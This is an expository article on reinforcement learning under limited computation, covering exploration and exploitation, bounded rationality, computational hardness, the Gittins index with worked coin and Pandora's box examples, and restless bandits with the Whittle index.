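# Decision making with limited computation in lifelong and reinforcement learning

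## Learning and computing as costs of a decision

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how agents learn to act from the rewards their actions bring. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses among actions, such as a program that plays Go, a warehouse robot, or a system that picks the treatment for the next patient in a trial. In lifelong or continual learning, the agent never finishes learning, because its environment keeps changing or is too large for it to represent. Such an agent gives up reward whenever it tries something to learn about it, and uses computation whenever it works out what to do.

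### A coin and a sure payment

A small example illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. In each round, an agent either flips a coin, which pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails, or takes a sure payment of 0.55. The agent does not know the coin's bias $\theta$, the long-run fraction of heads. It starts from a uniform prior, treating every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

With this prior, learning comes down to counting. After $s$ heads and $f$ tails in $n = s + f$ flips, the probability that the next flip lands heads is

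$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

The estimated probability of heads is 1/2 before any flip. If the first flip is heads, it rises to 2/3, and if tails, it falls to 1/3. After 70 heads in 100 flips, it is about 0.70. The order of the flips doesn't matter, so the counts of heads and tails, $(s, f)$, form a *belief state*, a summary of everything the agent has learned so far.

Treating the belief as a state turns the learning problem into a planning problem. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model in which an action taken in a state gives a reward and a random next state, with probabilities that depend only on that state and action. Here a flip in state $(s, f)$ leads to $(s+1, f)$ and a reward of 1 with the probability above, and otherwise to $(s, f+1)$ and a reward of 0. Taking the sure payment does not change the state. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The value of a policy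 from a given state is the total reward the agent can expect by following it.

Suppose two rounds remain. An agent that takes the sure payment twice collects 1.10. An agent that flips first expects only 0.50 from that flip, but it can then act on what it saw. After heads it flips again and expects 2/3, and after tails it takes the 0.55:

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.55 \approx 1.108.$$

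Flipping first is slightly better, even though the coin looks worse than the sure payment on current evidence. With only one round left, flipping would be a mistake, because the agent would have no later choice in which to use the result. This is the tension between exploration (acting to learn) and exploitation (acting on what is already known).

When the rounds go on forever, total reward can be infinite, so the agent needs another way to compare policies. One is *discounted reward*. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, so a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value. In the two-round example, the flip is still better with $\gamma = 0.9$ (1.0475 against 1.045) but worse with $\gamma = 0.5$ (about 0.80 against 0.83). An agent that discounts future rewards more heavily therefore has less reason to explore.

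The other common measure is *average reward*, the limit of the total reward divided by the number of rounds as that number grows. Any finite stretch of exploration leaves this limit unchanged. The agent could flip a bad coin a million times before settling on the sure payment, and its long-run average would still be 0.55. Mistakes from which the agent can recover therefore don't lower its average reward, however long the recovery takes, whereas early mistakes do lower its discounted reward.

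*Regret* is the reward lost compared with a stated benchmark policy, usually one chosen with full knowledge of the environment. If $\theta$ is 0.8, the benchmark always flips, and each sure payment the learner takes adds 0.25 to its expected regret. If $\theta$ is 0.3, each flip adds 0.25 instead. Averaged over the uniform prior, a benchmark chosen with knowledge of $\theta$ earns about 1.30 in expectation over two rounds, against 1.108 for the best learner. The difference of about 0.19 comes from not knowing $\theta$, and it would remain even if the learner had unlimited computation.

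The coin and the sure payment form a *bandit problem*, a repeated choice among options with uncertain payoffs, where playing one option leaves the others unchanged. The options are called arms, after the slot machines that gave the problem its name.

### Thinking has a separate price

The two-round calculation fits on one line. With one coin and 100 rounds, the agent can reach 5,151 belief states, and a computer can work backwards through them from the last round almost at once. Now give the agent ten coins, each with its own unknown bias. It has twenty counts to keep, and the number of belief states within reach in 100 rounds is about $3 \times 10^{22}$. The agent still has a simple formula for every probability it needs. What it lacks is the time to carry out the sums. (Bandits happen to have a way out, the Gittins index, which scores each arm from that arm's own state.)

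Chess is a purer case, because nothing is left to chance and both players see the whole board. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows about $10^{24}$ legal variations. Simon then tried a procedure that needs less computation on two middle-game positions. It looks for a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, checks the opponent's replies, and drops the move if a reply spoils it. Each position required examining fewer than 100 lines of play. Two positions are a small sample, and the procedure looks for a good move, not necessarily the best one. Still, the gap between the two numbers gives an idea of how much the computation can differ between procedures when there is nothing left to learn about the rules.

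Learning and computing are easy to confuse because an agent can gather evidence either by acting or by simulating. Go programs simulate, choosing a move by playing out many randomised games in memory. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes the two activities. In a bandit problem, every trial is a real action that affects reward, whereas a simulated trial uses computation, usually the same amount whether the simulated action is excellent or terrible.

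An agent with one real choice between the coin and the sure payment of 0.55 takes the payment. If it can first run one flip in a faithful simulator of the coin, it will choose the coin after heads and the payment after tails, which raises its expected reward to about 0.608. The simulated flip is worth running if its computing cost is less than the gain of 0.058. In the two-round game, the agent got the same improvement from a real flip, but it gave up 0.05 in expected reward because the coin's expected payoff was that much lower than the sure payment. If the coin's expected payoff were lower still, the agent would give up more by flipping the real coin, while the computing cost of a simulated flip would stay the same.

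Programmers had used rules designed for bandit problems to decide which moves a Go program should simulate. Hay and colleagues pointed out that these rules steer too strongly away from options that currently look poor, as though simulating a bad move were as damaging as playing it. Bandit rules also don't specify when to stop, but a Go program must eventually stop simulating and make a move.

An agent can sometimes make up for learning less by computing more, or the reverse. Careful planning gets more out of a few coin flips, and an agent that can easily flip the coin many times can manage with a crude rule. But computation cannot reveal the bias of a coin that the agent has never flipped and cannot simulate, and more flips will not shorten the search through $10^{24}$ lines of chess.

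### What classical decision theory leaves out

In classical decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The cost of exploration fits into this scheme because the consequences of flipping the coin include both the payment forgone and the better choice in the next round. Gregory Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* reports the received view among Bayesians that a rational agent never turns down free information. On that view, the apparent exceptions all involve a hidden cost of learning, and once that cost is counted, the agent faces an ordinary trade-off between the quality of a choice and the cost of making it.

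Computation fits less well, partly because the theory sets a standard for acts but doesn't give a method for finding them. A textbook chapter, *Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of someone on a walk, who at any moment could do millions of things, from adding 181 and 457 to humming the national anthem. Computing the expected utility of each would be hopeless. The chapter argues that the principle of maximizing expected utility doesn't require this computation, since it only specifies which act the walker should choose. That is a fair defence of the principle as a standard, but it is not much help to someone building an agent, because some process inside the agent must still produce the act, and that process takes time.

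The other part of the reason is what the theory assumes about belief. The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds* describes a "Standard Picture" on which rationality consists entirely in consistency or coherence, for instance in having probabilities that obey the probability axioms. An agent that was fully rational by this standard would already be certain of every logical truth, including the product of any two numbers and whether White can force a win at chess. It could never learn anything new from a calculation, so it would have no reason to do one, and the theory has no need to account for the cost of computing.

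Russell and Subramanian argued in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments, because choosing an action requires computation and computation takes time. Running the ideal calculation slowly does not help much, since a chess program that did so would find the right move but might take $10^{50}$ times too long.

Two older proposals tried to account for the missing cost. Simon proposed replacing the "global rationality" of economic theory with a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms have, an approach now known as *bounded rationality*. The statistician I. J. Good, who was thinking about how to control chess search, defined *Type II rationality* as maximising expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs".

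Good's definition does not fully solve the problem, because selecting the right amount of deliberation is also a computation. Russell and Subramanian observed that this computation is often harder than the original decision. They proposed bounded optimality, which is the goal of finding the best program that a given machine can run. This standard applies to whole programs instead of single acts.

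### The language of hard problems

Whether a computation is feasible for an agent depends on how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, $n$, such as the number of arms or of states in an MDP. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Doubling $n$ multiplies the number of steps by eight if it grows as $n^3$, but if it grows as $2^n$, adding a single item is enough to double it. At $n = 100$, $n^3$ is a million steps and $2^n$ is more than $10^{30}$.

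A polynomial number of belief states can still be too large to use, even though computer scientists use "polynomial" as a rough synonym for "manageable". With ten coins, the number of belief states grows as the twentieth power of the number of rounds. It also grows rapidly as coins are added, which is the growth that matters to an agent with many options.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one. The standard example is 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions, each joining three true-or-false variables (or their negations) with "or", and the task is to determine whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every condition. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the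 class. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, but this question, known as P versus NP, remains open. An AI-produced proof in November 2026 settled only an algebraic analogue, which Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

Proving that a problem is NP-hard shows how difficult it is relative to other problems, but does not show that solving it takes exponential time. Until October 2026, many researchers assumed that 3-SAT needs a number of steps exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI then published a faster algorithm. According to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), its running time is below exponential but still far above any polynomial, and it brings no improvement for other NP-hard problems such as the travelling salesman problem.

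PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because a computer can test candidate solutions one after another and reuse the same memory each time. A *PSPACE-hard* problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, so a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for every problem in NP.

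Planning under uncertainty is often this hard, and the coin helps show why. A solution to a planning problem may need a different instruction for every sequence of observations, and 100 flips can come out in $2^{100}$ ways. Nobody can write out such a plan, let alone check it quickly. The single coin is easier because only the counts of heads and tails matter, which reduces those sequences to 5,151 belief states. Other problems may have no such summary. Hardness results describe the worst case, though, so problems with helpful structure may still be easier to solve, and approximate answers may be easier to find.

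The coin problem has helpful features that are easy to overlook. The coin is still there after the agent takes the sure payment, and a run of tails costs only a few rounds of income. Suppose instead that the coin were in another room, behind a door that might lock. Walking over to try it would change the agent's later options, and a wrong guess could have permanent effects. A reinforcement learner in a general environment is in this position, since its actions affect where it is, what it can still learn and what it can still earn. Which methods keep the two costs manageable, and do they still work when the learner's actions change its situation?

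## How the Gittins index solves the bandit problem

An agent with ten coins of unknown bias cannot plan by working through every combination of heads and tails, because there are far too many. Instead, it can compute a score for each coin, called the Gittins index, from that coin's record alone. If the agent discounts future rewards, always flipping the coin with the highest score is an optimal strategy. The idea is easiest to follow in a problem where one look at an option reveals everything about it.

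### Pandora's box

The economist Martin Weitzman studied the Pandora's box problem, in which an agent faces several closed boxes. The agent knows what each box costs to open and how likely it is to contain each possible prize. It can open the boxes in any order and stop at any point, but it can take only one prize, and only from a box it has opened.

Scully and Terenin (2025) work through an example with three boxes in *The Gittins Index*. One is already open and holds 10. The other two cost 1 each to open. Box 1 holds 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing, and Box 2 holds 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing.

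On its own, box 1 is worth 6 on average after the opening cost, and box 2 is worth 2.6. Both figures are well below 10, so it may look as though the agent should stop. But the agent keeps the 10 while it searches. If it opens box 1 and then takes the better prize, it expects

$$\tfrac12\cdot 14+\tfrac12\cdot 10-1=11,$$

and the same sum for box 2 gives 10.6. So the agent should open something, and box 1 seems the better choice. *One-step lookahead*, the rule of picking whatever would be best if the agent had to stop straight afterwards, opens box 1.

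This is a mistake, because an agent that finds the first box empty still has the 10 and should go on to open the other box. The table shows what the agent ends up with, after opening costs, for each order and each possible content of the boxes.

| Box 1 holds | Box 2 holds | Probability | Result if box 1 is first | Result if box 2 is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 18 | 0.1 | 13 | 17 |
| 14 | 0 | 0.4 | 13 | 12 |
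| 0 | 18 | 0.1 | 16 | 17 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 8 | 8 |
| Expected value | | | 11.3 | 11.4 |

If both boxes hold a prize, starting with box 1 leaves the agent 4 worse off, because it stops after finding the 14 and never finds the 18. If only box 1 holds a prize, starting there leaves the agent 1 better off. The second case is four times as likely, so the two cancel out. That leaves the third row, where an agent that starts with box 2 does better because it finds the 18 without first paying to open an empty box. Starting with box 2 is the best policy. One-step lookahead loses only 0.1 here, but Scully and Terenin point to other sets of boxes where the loss can be arbitrarily large.

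Comparing every order in this way becomes hopeless with many boxes. Weitzman's solution starts from a question about one box at a time. How large would the prize in hand have to be before opening this box stopped being worthwhile? For a box with prize $v$ and opening cost $c$, the answer is the number $g$ that solves

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(v-g,\,0)]=c.$$

The left side is the average improvement over a prize of $g$, and at the break-even point it equals the cost. For box 1 the equation is $\tfrac12(14-g)=1$, which gives $g=12$. For box 2 it is $\tfrac15(18-g)=1$, which gives $g=13$. These numbers are the Gittins indices of the two boxes. The index of an open box is the prize inside it.

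The optimal policy is to always take the option with the highest index. If box 1 has an index of 12, box 2 has 13 and the open box has 10, the agent opens box 2. It stops if it finds 18, and opens box 1 if it finds nothing. If the open box held 12.5 instead, the agent would open box 2 but never box 1.

One-step lookahead also scores the boxes one by one, but its scores depend on the prize in hand. Box 1 has the higher expected improvement when the prize in hand is 10, but box 2 does when it is 12. The Gittins index of a closed box doesn't depend on the prize in hand or on the other boxes, so the agent can compute it once and keep it.

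### From boxes to arms

Opening a box reveals its value all at once, while flipping a coin reveals its bias gradually and yields rewards along the way. The same comparison with a sure alternative still works for the coin. For any arm whose state changes only when the agent plays it, let $r(x)$ be the expected reward from playing it in state $x$. For a coin, the state is the number of heads and tails so far, and $r(x)$ is the estimated probability of heads.

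Suppose the agent has only this arm, and in each round it either plays the arm or takes a sure payment of $\lambda$. Once it takes the payment, it will keep taking it forever, because the arm doesn't change when it isn't played and so the agent faces the same choice in the next round. The agent therefore only has to decide when to stop playing. If $\lambda$ is very low, it should play at least once, and if $\lambda$ is very high, it should take the payment immediately. The *Gittins index* of the state, $G(x)$, is the value of $\lambda$ at which these two choices are equally good.

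A sure payment for ever is worth $\lambda/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The index is therefore the $\lambda$ that satisfies

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma}=\sup_{\tau\ge 1}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r(x_t)+\gamma^{\tau}\frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

Here $\tau$ is the round in which the agent stops playing the arm, and "sup" means that the agent uses the best possible stopping rule. The rule can depend only on what the agent has seen so far.

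While the agent plays, it gives up $\lambda$ in each round. At the break-even point, the discounted rewards from the arm exactly cover these lost payments. Rearranging gives a second definition, which appears in Richard Weber's lecture slides, *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*:

$$G(x)=\sup_{\tau\ge 1}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r(x_t)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\right]}.$$

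The numerator is the discounted reward up to the stopping point, and the denominator is the discounted time. The index is thus the highest reward per unit of discounted time that an agent can get from the arm, starting from its current state, if it can choose when to stop.

Weber applies the ratio to a machine that has to process several jobs, each with a known length and a payment on completion. Suppose one job pays 10 after five steps and another pays 3 after one step, with $\gamma=0.9$. Stopping a job early earns nothing, so the first job's index is its discounted payment, 5.90, divided by five steps of discounted time, 4.10, or about 1.44. The second job's index is 2.7, so the machine should do it first. That order earns a discounted total of about 8.01, compared with 7.50 for the reverse order.

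### The index of a coin

The coin with a uniform prior takes more work, because the best time to stop depends on how the flips come out. Let $\gamma=0.9$, so a sure payment of $\lambda$ in every round is worth $10\lambda$.

Start with a crude rule. The agent flips once. After heads it commits to the coin for ever, and after tails it takes the sure payment for ever. The first flip is worth 1/2. Heads comes up half the time, and from then on the agent expects 2/3 per round, which is worth $0.9\cdot10\cdot\tfrac23=6$ at the start. The discounted reward from the coin is therefore $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot 6=3.5$. The discounted time spent on it is $1+\tfrac12\cdot 9=5.5$. The ratio is

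$$\frac{3.5}{5.5}=\frac{7}{11}\approx 0.636.$$

Even an agent limited to a single trial should therefore prefer the coin to any sure payment below 0.636, although the coin's expected payoff is 0.5.

More flexible rules do better. If the agent flips until the first tails and then stops, the ratio rises to about 0.677. The best rule gives 0.7029, which is the coin's Gittins index, according to the table of indices in Weber's slides. The same table shows when to stop, because the agent should stop when the coin's index falls below its starting value. Tails on the first or second flip ends the play. If the first tails comes after two heads, the agent should continue, because the index is then 0.7072, which is still above 0.7029.

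The index exceeds the coin's expected payoff by about 0.203, which is the value of learning at this discount factor. The next table gives the index for small numbers of flips, with the estimated probability of heads in brackets.

| | 0 heads | 1 head | 2 heads | 3 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tails | 0.703 (0.500) | 0.800 (0.667) | 0.845 (0.750) | 0.872 (0.800) |
| 1 tails | 0.500 (0.333) | 0.635 (0.500) | 0.707 (0.600) | 0.754 (0.667) |
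| 2 tails | 0.380 (0.250) | 0.516 (0.400) | 0.601 (0.500) | 0.658 (0.571) |
| 3 tails | 0.302 (0.200) | 0.434 (0.333) | 0.518 (0.429) | 0.581 (0.500) |

All four entries on the diagonal have an estimate of 0.5, but the index falls from 0.703 to 0.581 as the evidence grows. After seven heads and seven tails, it is 0.545. The agent has less left to learn about a coin it has flipped many times, so another flip is worth less beyond its immediate reward.

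The Gittins index can rank two options in the opposite order from their estimated success rates. Weber compares two drugs in a clinical trial, one with one success and two failures, and the other with five successes and six failures. Their estimated success rates are 0.40 and about 0.46, but their indices are 0.5163 and 0.5156. The agent should therefore give the next patient the first drug, which has a lower estimated success rate but has been tested less.

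The value of learning also depends on the agent's patience. With $\gamma=0$ the index equals the expected payoff, because the agent cares only about the next flip. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) shows that, for arms with a normally distributed prior, the index approaches an upper quantile of the prior as the agent becomes very patient. A very patient agent therefore values an arm at roughly the highest average reward that it could plausibly have. If the arm is that good, the agent can collect its rewards for a long time, which outweighs the reward lost while finding out.

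### The theorem and why it holds

Others had scored a coin against a sure payment before Gittins took up the problem. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) traces the idea to Bradt and colleagues, who found a critical value of this kind for a fixed number of flips. Richard Bellman then found one for an endless series of discounted flips. Both results covered only a choice between one unknown arm and one known arm. The best policy for several unknown arms remained so hard to find that many considered the problem intractable. Peter Whittle, a Cambridge statistician, recalled that when someone suggested it had been solved, a well-known colleague replied that it was "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

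John Gittins and David Jones presented the solution at a meeting in Budapest in 1972 and published it in 1974. They showed that the number obtained by comparing each arm with a sure payment is also the right number for comparing the arms with each other. Suppose that

- the arms are independent, so that playing one gives no information about another;
- an arm changes state only when the agent plays it;
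- the agent plays exactly one arm in each round;
- rewards are bounded, and the agent discounts them by a constant $\gamma<1$ over an unlimited number of rounds.

Then a policy is optimal if and only if it always plays an arm with the highest current Gittins index. Scully and Terenin's version also covers problems without discounting in which every arm is certain to reach an end state if the agent keeps playing it. Pandora's box is one such problem.

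It is surprising that such a simple rule is optimal, because the agent computes each index as if the other arms didn't exist. Weber lists about twenty published proofs. His own, from Weber (1992), *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits*, is perhaps the easiest to follow, and the slides present it as a story about a gambler.

Suppose a casino charges the gambler a fee for each play of an arm, and the gambler may quit at any time. The highest fee at which the gambler can still break even on average is the arm's Gittins index, since the index is the best rate of reward per unit of time. The casino starts by charging this fee. If poor results push the index below the fee, the gambler will want to quit, so the casino lowers the fee to the new index, which is just enough to keep the gambler playing. If good results raise the index, the casino leaves the fee unchanged. The fee therefore never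 rises, and it always equals the lowest index the arm has had so far. Weber calls this fee the *prevailing charge*.

When the gambler has several arms, each with its own prevailing charge, no policy can make an expected profit. An expected profit overall would require one on at least one arm, and the casino has set the charges so that no arm offers one. Under any policy, the expected discounted rewards are therefore at most the expected discounted charges.

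The next step is to find the policy that maximizes the discounted total of the charges the gambler pays. The charges on each arm form a sequence that never rises, and the gambler's choices determine only how these sequences are merged. Discounting gives earlier payments more weight, so the gambler pays the most by always playing the arm with the highest current charge. In Weber's example, one arm's charges run 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3 and the other's run 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2, so the gambler pays 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2. This step works only because each arm's sequence stays the same while the gambler plays other arms.

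The index policy breaks even because the gambler never leaves an arm when good results have raised its index above its charge. A gambler who left then could fall short of breaking even, because the remaining plays are profitable on average and the gambler needs that profit to make up for the occasions when the arm did badly. Under the index policy, an arm that had the highest index before the good results still has the highest index after them, so the gambler keeps playing it. The gambler leaves an arm only when its index has dropped to a new low, which is also when the casino cuts the charge.

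The index policy therefore earns exactly what it pays in charges, and it pays at least as much as any other policy. Since no policy can earn more than it pays, no policy can earn more than the index policy.

### What the index saves in computation

A bandit problem with ten arms of 100 states each has $100^{10}=10^{20}$ joint states. A planner that treats it as one Markov decision process would need more than 3,000 years for a single pass through them at a billion states per second, and the usual methods need many passes. With the Gittins index, the planner solves ten separate problems of 100 states and stores 1,000 numbers. It then makes each decision by looking up ten numbers and picking the largest. Adding an eleventh arm multiplies the number of joint states by 100 but adds only one more 100-state problem.

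An algorithm can compute the indices of a single arm by slowly raising the sure payment from a value so low that the agent should play the arm in every state. As the payment rises, the agent becomes willing to stop in one state after another, and the payment at which this happens in a given state is that state's index. For any fixed set of states in which the agent plays, a system of linear equations gives the value of the policy. Removing one state from the set changes only one row of the system, so the algorithm can update the previous solution instead of solving the system again.

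Methods based on such updates need about $\tfrac23n^3$ arithmetic operations for an arm with $n$ states, or roughly 670,000 for 100 states. Gast, Gaujal and Khun (2022), in *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time*, reduced the growth rate to about $n^{2.53}$ by combining the updates with fast multiplication of large matrices, although an earlier author had thought any improvement on $\tfrac23n^3$ unlikely. Their program handles an arm with 1,000 states in under a second and one with 15,000 states in under ten minutes. Scully and Terenin describe this algorithm as the state of the art for arms with finitely many states.

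A coin has infinitely many belief states, since the agent can always flip it again. But with discounting at $\gamma=0.9$, a reward 100 flips away is worth less than one thirty-thousandth as much as an immediate one, so the agent can cut off the table of heads and tails after 100 flips with little error. That leaves 5,151 belief states, and ten coins with the same prior can share one table.

The Gittins index is harder to compute when an arm's state is continuous, such as an estimated average that can take any value. The planner cannot list all the states, so it has to approximate the stop-or-continue problem, and it must solve that problem for enough different sure payments to locate the break-even point. It can divide the range into a fine grid when the state has one or two continuous quantities, but the grid becomes too large when there are many. Scully and Terenin consider computing indices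 for continuous states a significant open problem outside special cases such as Pandora's box.

A recent application to language models shows that helpful structure can make a continuous problem easy. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) considers someone who must choose among many configurations, each a combination of a model, a prompting technique and settings. Testing a configuration on a batch of benchmark questions costs money and gives a noisy measurement of its average score. As in Pandora's box, the tester pays to learn and benefits only from the final choice.

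Xie and colleagues model the tester's belief about each average score as a normal distribution. Each batch shifts the estimate up or down by a random amount, and the typical size of the shift depends only on how many batches have come before. If both the estimate and the sure alternative rise by 0.1, the decision whether to continue stays the same. The index is therefore the current estimate plus a correction that depends only on the number of batches so far. Configurations with the same costs and initial uncertainty can share one list of corrections, whatever their estimates. Xie and colleagues compute this list in advance on a grid, so finding an index takes one lookup and one addition.

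In experiments on four standard benchmarks, the method often found a configuration almost as good as the best one using 1 to 2 per cent of the resources needed to test every configuration. The proof of optimality covers a stricter version of the problem, in which the tester must finish testing a configuration before choosing it. The practical method drops this requirement and uses a separate rule to decide which configuration to recommend.

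### Why an optimal agent may stop learning

The Gittins policy maximises expected discounted reward, but it doesn't always find the best arm. Suppose the agent can flip the coin with a uniform prior or take a sure payment of 0.6, again with $\gamma=0.9$. The coin's index is 0.703, so the agent flips. If the first flip is tails, the index falls to 0.500 and the agent takes the sure payment. The coin's record changes only when it is flipped, so its index stays at 0.500 and the agent never flips it again. Yet after one tails there is still a probability of 0.16 that the coin's bias is above 0.6, in which case the optimal policy takes the worse option for ever.

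If the coin's true bias is 0.9, the agent makes this mistake after the first flip one time in ten, and then gives up an average of 0.3 in every later round. An observer who knew the bias would want the agent to try again, but the agent has seen only one flip. After tails, it expects 1/3 from another flip, which is 0.267 less than the sure payment. It gives tails a probability of 2/3 on that flip, and even heads would raise the coin's index only to 0.635, barely above 0.6. After one tails, the probability that the coin's bias is 0.9 or more is only 1 per cent.

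Economists call this *incomplete learning*. In 1974, Michael Rothschild studied a seller who chooses among a finite number of prices without knowing how demand depends on price. He showed that the seller may never find out which price is best, even when following the optimal policy. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, study incomplete learning in bandit problems, where an agent's data depend on its earlier choices.

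In the coin example, the only permanent mistake the agent can make is to abandon a good coin, because it then gets no further evidence about that coin. If it keeps flipping a bad coin, the evidence eventually lowers the coin's index below the sure payment, and the agent leaves. With two unknown coins, the agent can also get stuck on the worse one if that coin's index stays above the frozen index of the coin it has left.

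A more patient agent accepts more tails before giving up on a coin, so it makes the mistake less often. But for any fixed discount factor below 1, a long enough run of tails at the start will make it give up on any coin that doesn't always land heads.

Discounting makes this acceptable. Two agents that differ only in how they add up rewards can make different choices about whether to flip again after the first tails. Under average reward, any finite number of extra flips does not change the long-run average, whereas a permanent loss of 0.3 per round lowers it by 0.3. Herbert Robbins had already shown in 1952 that some policies reach the best possible average as the number of rounds grows. With the coin and the sure payment, such a policy has to keep going back to the coin, though it can do so less and less often.

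## What the index theorem assumes and what happens without it

The Gittins index breaks one large planning problem into many small ones. The proof of the index theorem relies on five features of a bandit problem: an arm changes only when the agent plays it, switching between arms carries no penalty, each step of delay shrinks rewards by the same factor, playing one arm reveals nothing about the others, and there is only one way to play each arm. Many practical problems lack at least one of these features. In those problems, the optimal policy is usually much harder to find, but index rules often still do well.

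### Arms that change while unplayed

Researchers call an arm *restless* if its state can change while the agent plays another arm. For example, a machine wears out between inspections, and a skill fades without practice.

Restless arms violate two assumptions of the argument. The definition of the index assumes that an agent that takes the sure payment once will keep taking it, but a restless arm may improve while the agent isn't playing it, so the agent may want to return. Weber's casino argument also assumes that each arm's sequence of charges doesn't depend on how long the arm goes unplayed.

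Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1994), in *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control*, proved that finding the best policy for restless arms is PSPACE-hard, even when all the arms follow the same known rules and nothing is random. The agent has nothing to learn in that case, so the difficulty is entirely computational. While the agent plays one arm, all the others keep changing, so it has to plan far ahead to play the right arm at the right time. The 1999 journal version, *The Complexity of Optimal Queuing Network Control*, adds that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can also be solved with a polynomial amount of memory.

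The usual substitute for the Gittins index comes from a 1988 paper by Whittle, which Niño-Mora reviews. Suppose the agent has $N$ arms and must play exactly $M$ of them in each round. Whittle relaxed this rule, so that the agent only has to play $M$ arms per round *on average*. The agent can then treat the arms separately if it receives a subsidy $\lambda$ for each arm it leaves resting. For each arm it maximises the long-run average of

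$$r(x,a)+\lambda(1-a),$$

where $x$ is the arm's state, $r$ is the reward, and $a$ is 1 for playing and 0 for resting. At the right subsidy, the agent chooses to play $M$ arms on average. The *Whittle index* of a state is the subsidy at which playing and resting are equally good there. Whittle proposed going back to the original rule and playing the $M$ arms with the highest indices. In the discounted version, the index of an arm that stands still while unplayed is its Gittins index.

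*Achieving Exponential Asymptotic Optimality in Average-Reward Restless Bandits without Global Attractor Assumption* (2024) gives an example in which the relaxation can double the best possible average reward. Each arm alternates between states A and B whatever the agent does. Resting in A earns 1, playing in B earns 1, and the other two combinations earn nothing. The Whittle index is therefore −1 in A and 1 in B. Suppose the agent must play half of the arms in each round. In the relaxed problem it can play every arm in B and none in A, which earns 1 per arm in every round. But if all the arms start in A, they are always in the same state as each other, so half of them get the wrong action in each round. Every policy, including Whittle's rule, then earns an average of 1/2 per arm.

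Some arms have no Whittle index. Consider a machine that the agent can service now at a cost of 1, after which it can stand idle for two rounds. If the agent skips the service, it has to attend to the machine in both of the next two rounds. With a subsidy of $\lambda$ per idle round, skipping the service earns $\lambda$ over the three rounds, and doing it earns $2\lambda-1$. At a subsidy of 0.5, skipping is better (0.5 against 0). At a subsidy of 2, the service is better (3 against 2) because it allows more idle rounds later. Raising the subsidy has changed the better action from resting (skipping the service) to playing (doing it), so no single subsidy marks the point where resting becomes worthwhile. An arm is *indexable* if raising the subsidy never causes this change in any state.

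Whittle knew of no simple test for indexability, but Niño-Mora later found conditions that guarantee it. For an arm with $n$ states that meets these conditions, the algorithm in *A fast-pivoting algorithm for Whittle's restless bandit index* (Niño-Mora, 2020) computes all the indices in about $\tfrac23n^3$ operations, the same number as for the Gittins index. Proving indexability and computing the index remain the main challenges for new types of arm, according to *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* (2026).

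Whittle conjectured that the index rule becomes optimal as the number of arms grows, provided the agent always plays the same fraction of them. Richard Weber and Gideon Weiss proved this in 1990 for indexable arms under some further conditions. The most demanding is the *global attractor* condition. With thousands of identical arms, chance averages out and the share of arms in each state changes almost predictably. The condition requires these shares to settle at the ideal mix from any starting point, but under some index rules they cycle around it for ever.

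Hong, Xie and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unichain and Aperiodicity are Sufficient for Asymptotic Optimality of Average-Reward Restless Bandits* that this condition is hard to check and that Whittle's rule remains suboptimal in some known examples that violate it. Up to 20 per cent of the problems they generated from certain sparse random distributions violated it. They therefore designed policies that don't rely on a fixed ranking of states. These policies find each arm's ideal action in the relaxed problem, choose a group of arms in which nearly all can take that action within the budget, and enlarge the group over time. With $N$ arms, the loss per arm is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, so having 100 times as many arms makes the bound a tenth as large.

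The proof requires only that an arm's long-run behaviour under the ideal single-arm policy does not depend on its starting state and does not repeat with a fixed period. The alternating arms above fail the second requirement. The proof covers many copies of one arm whose rules the agent already knows. *Weakly-Coupled Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (2026) reports that policies that are asymptotically optimal in general also need more computation than Whittle's rule.

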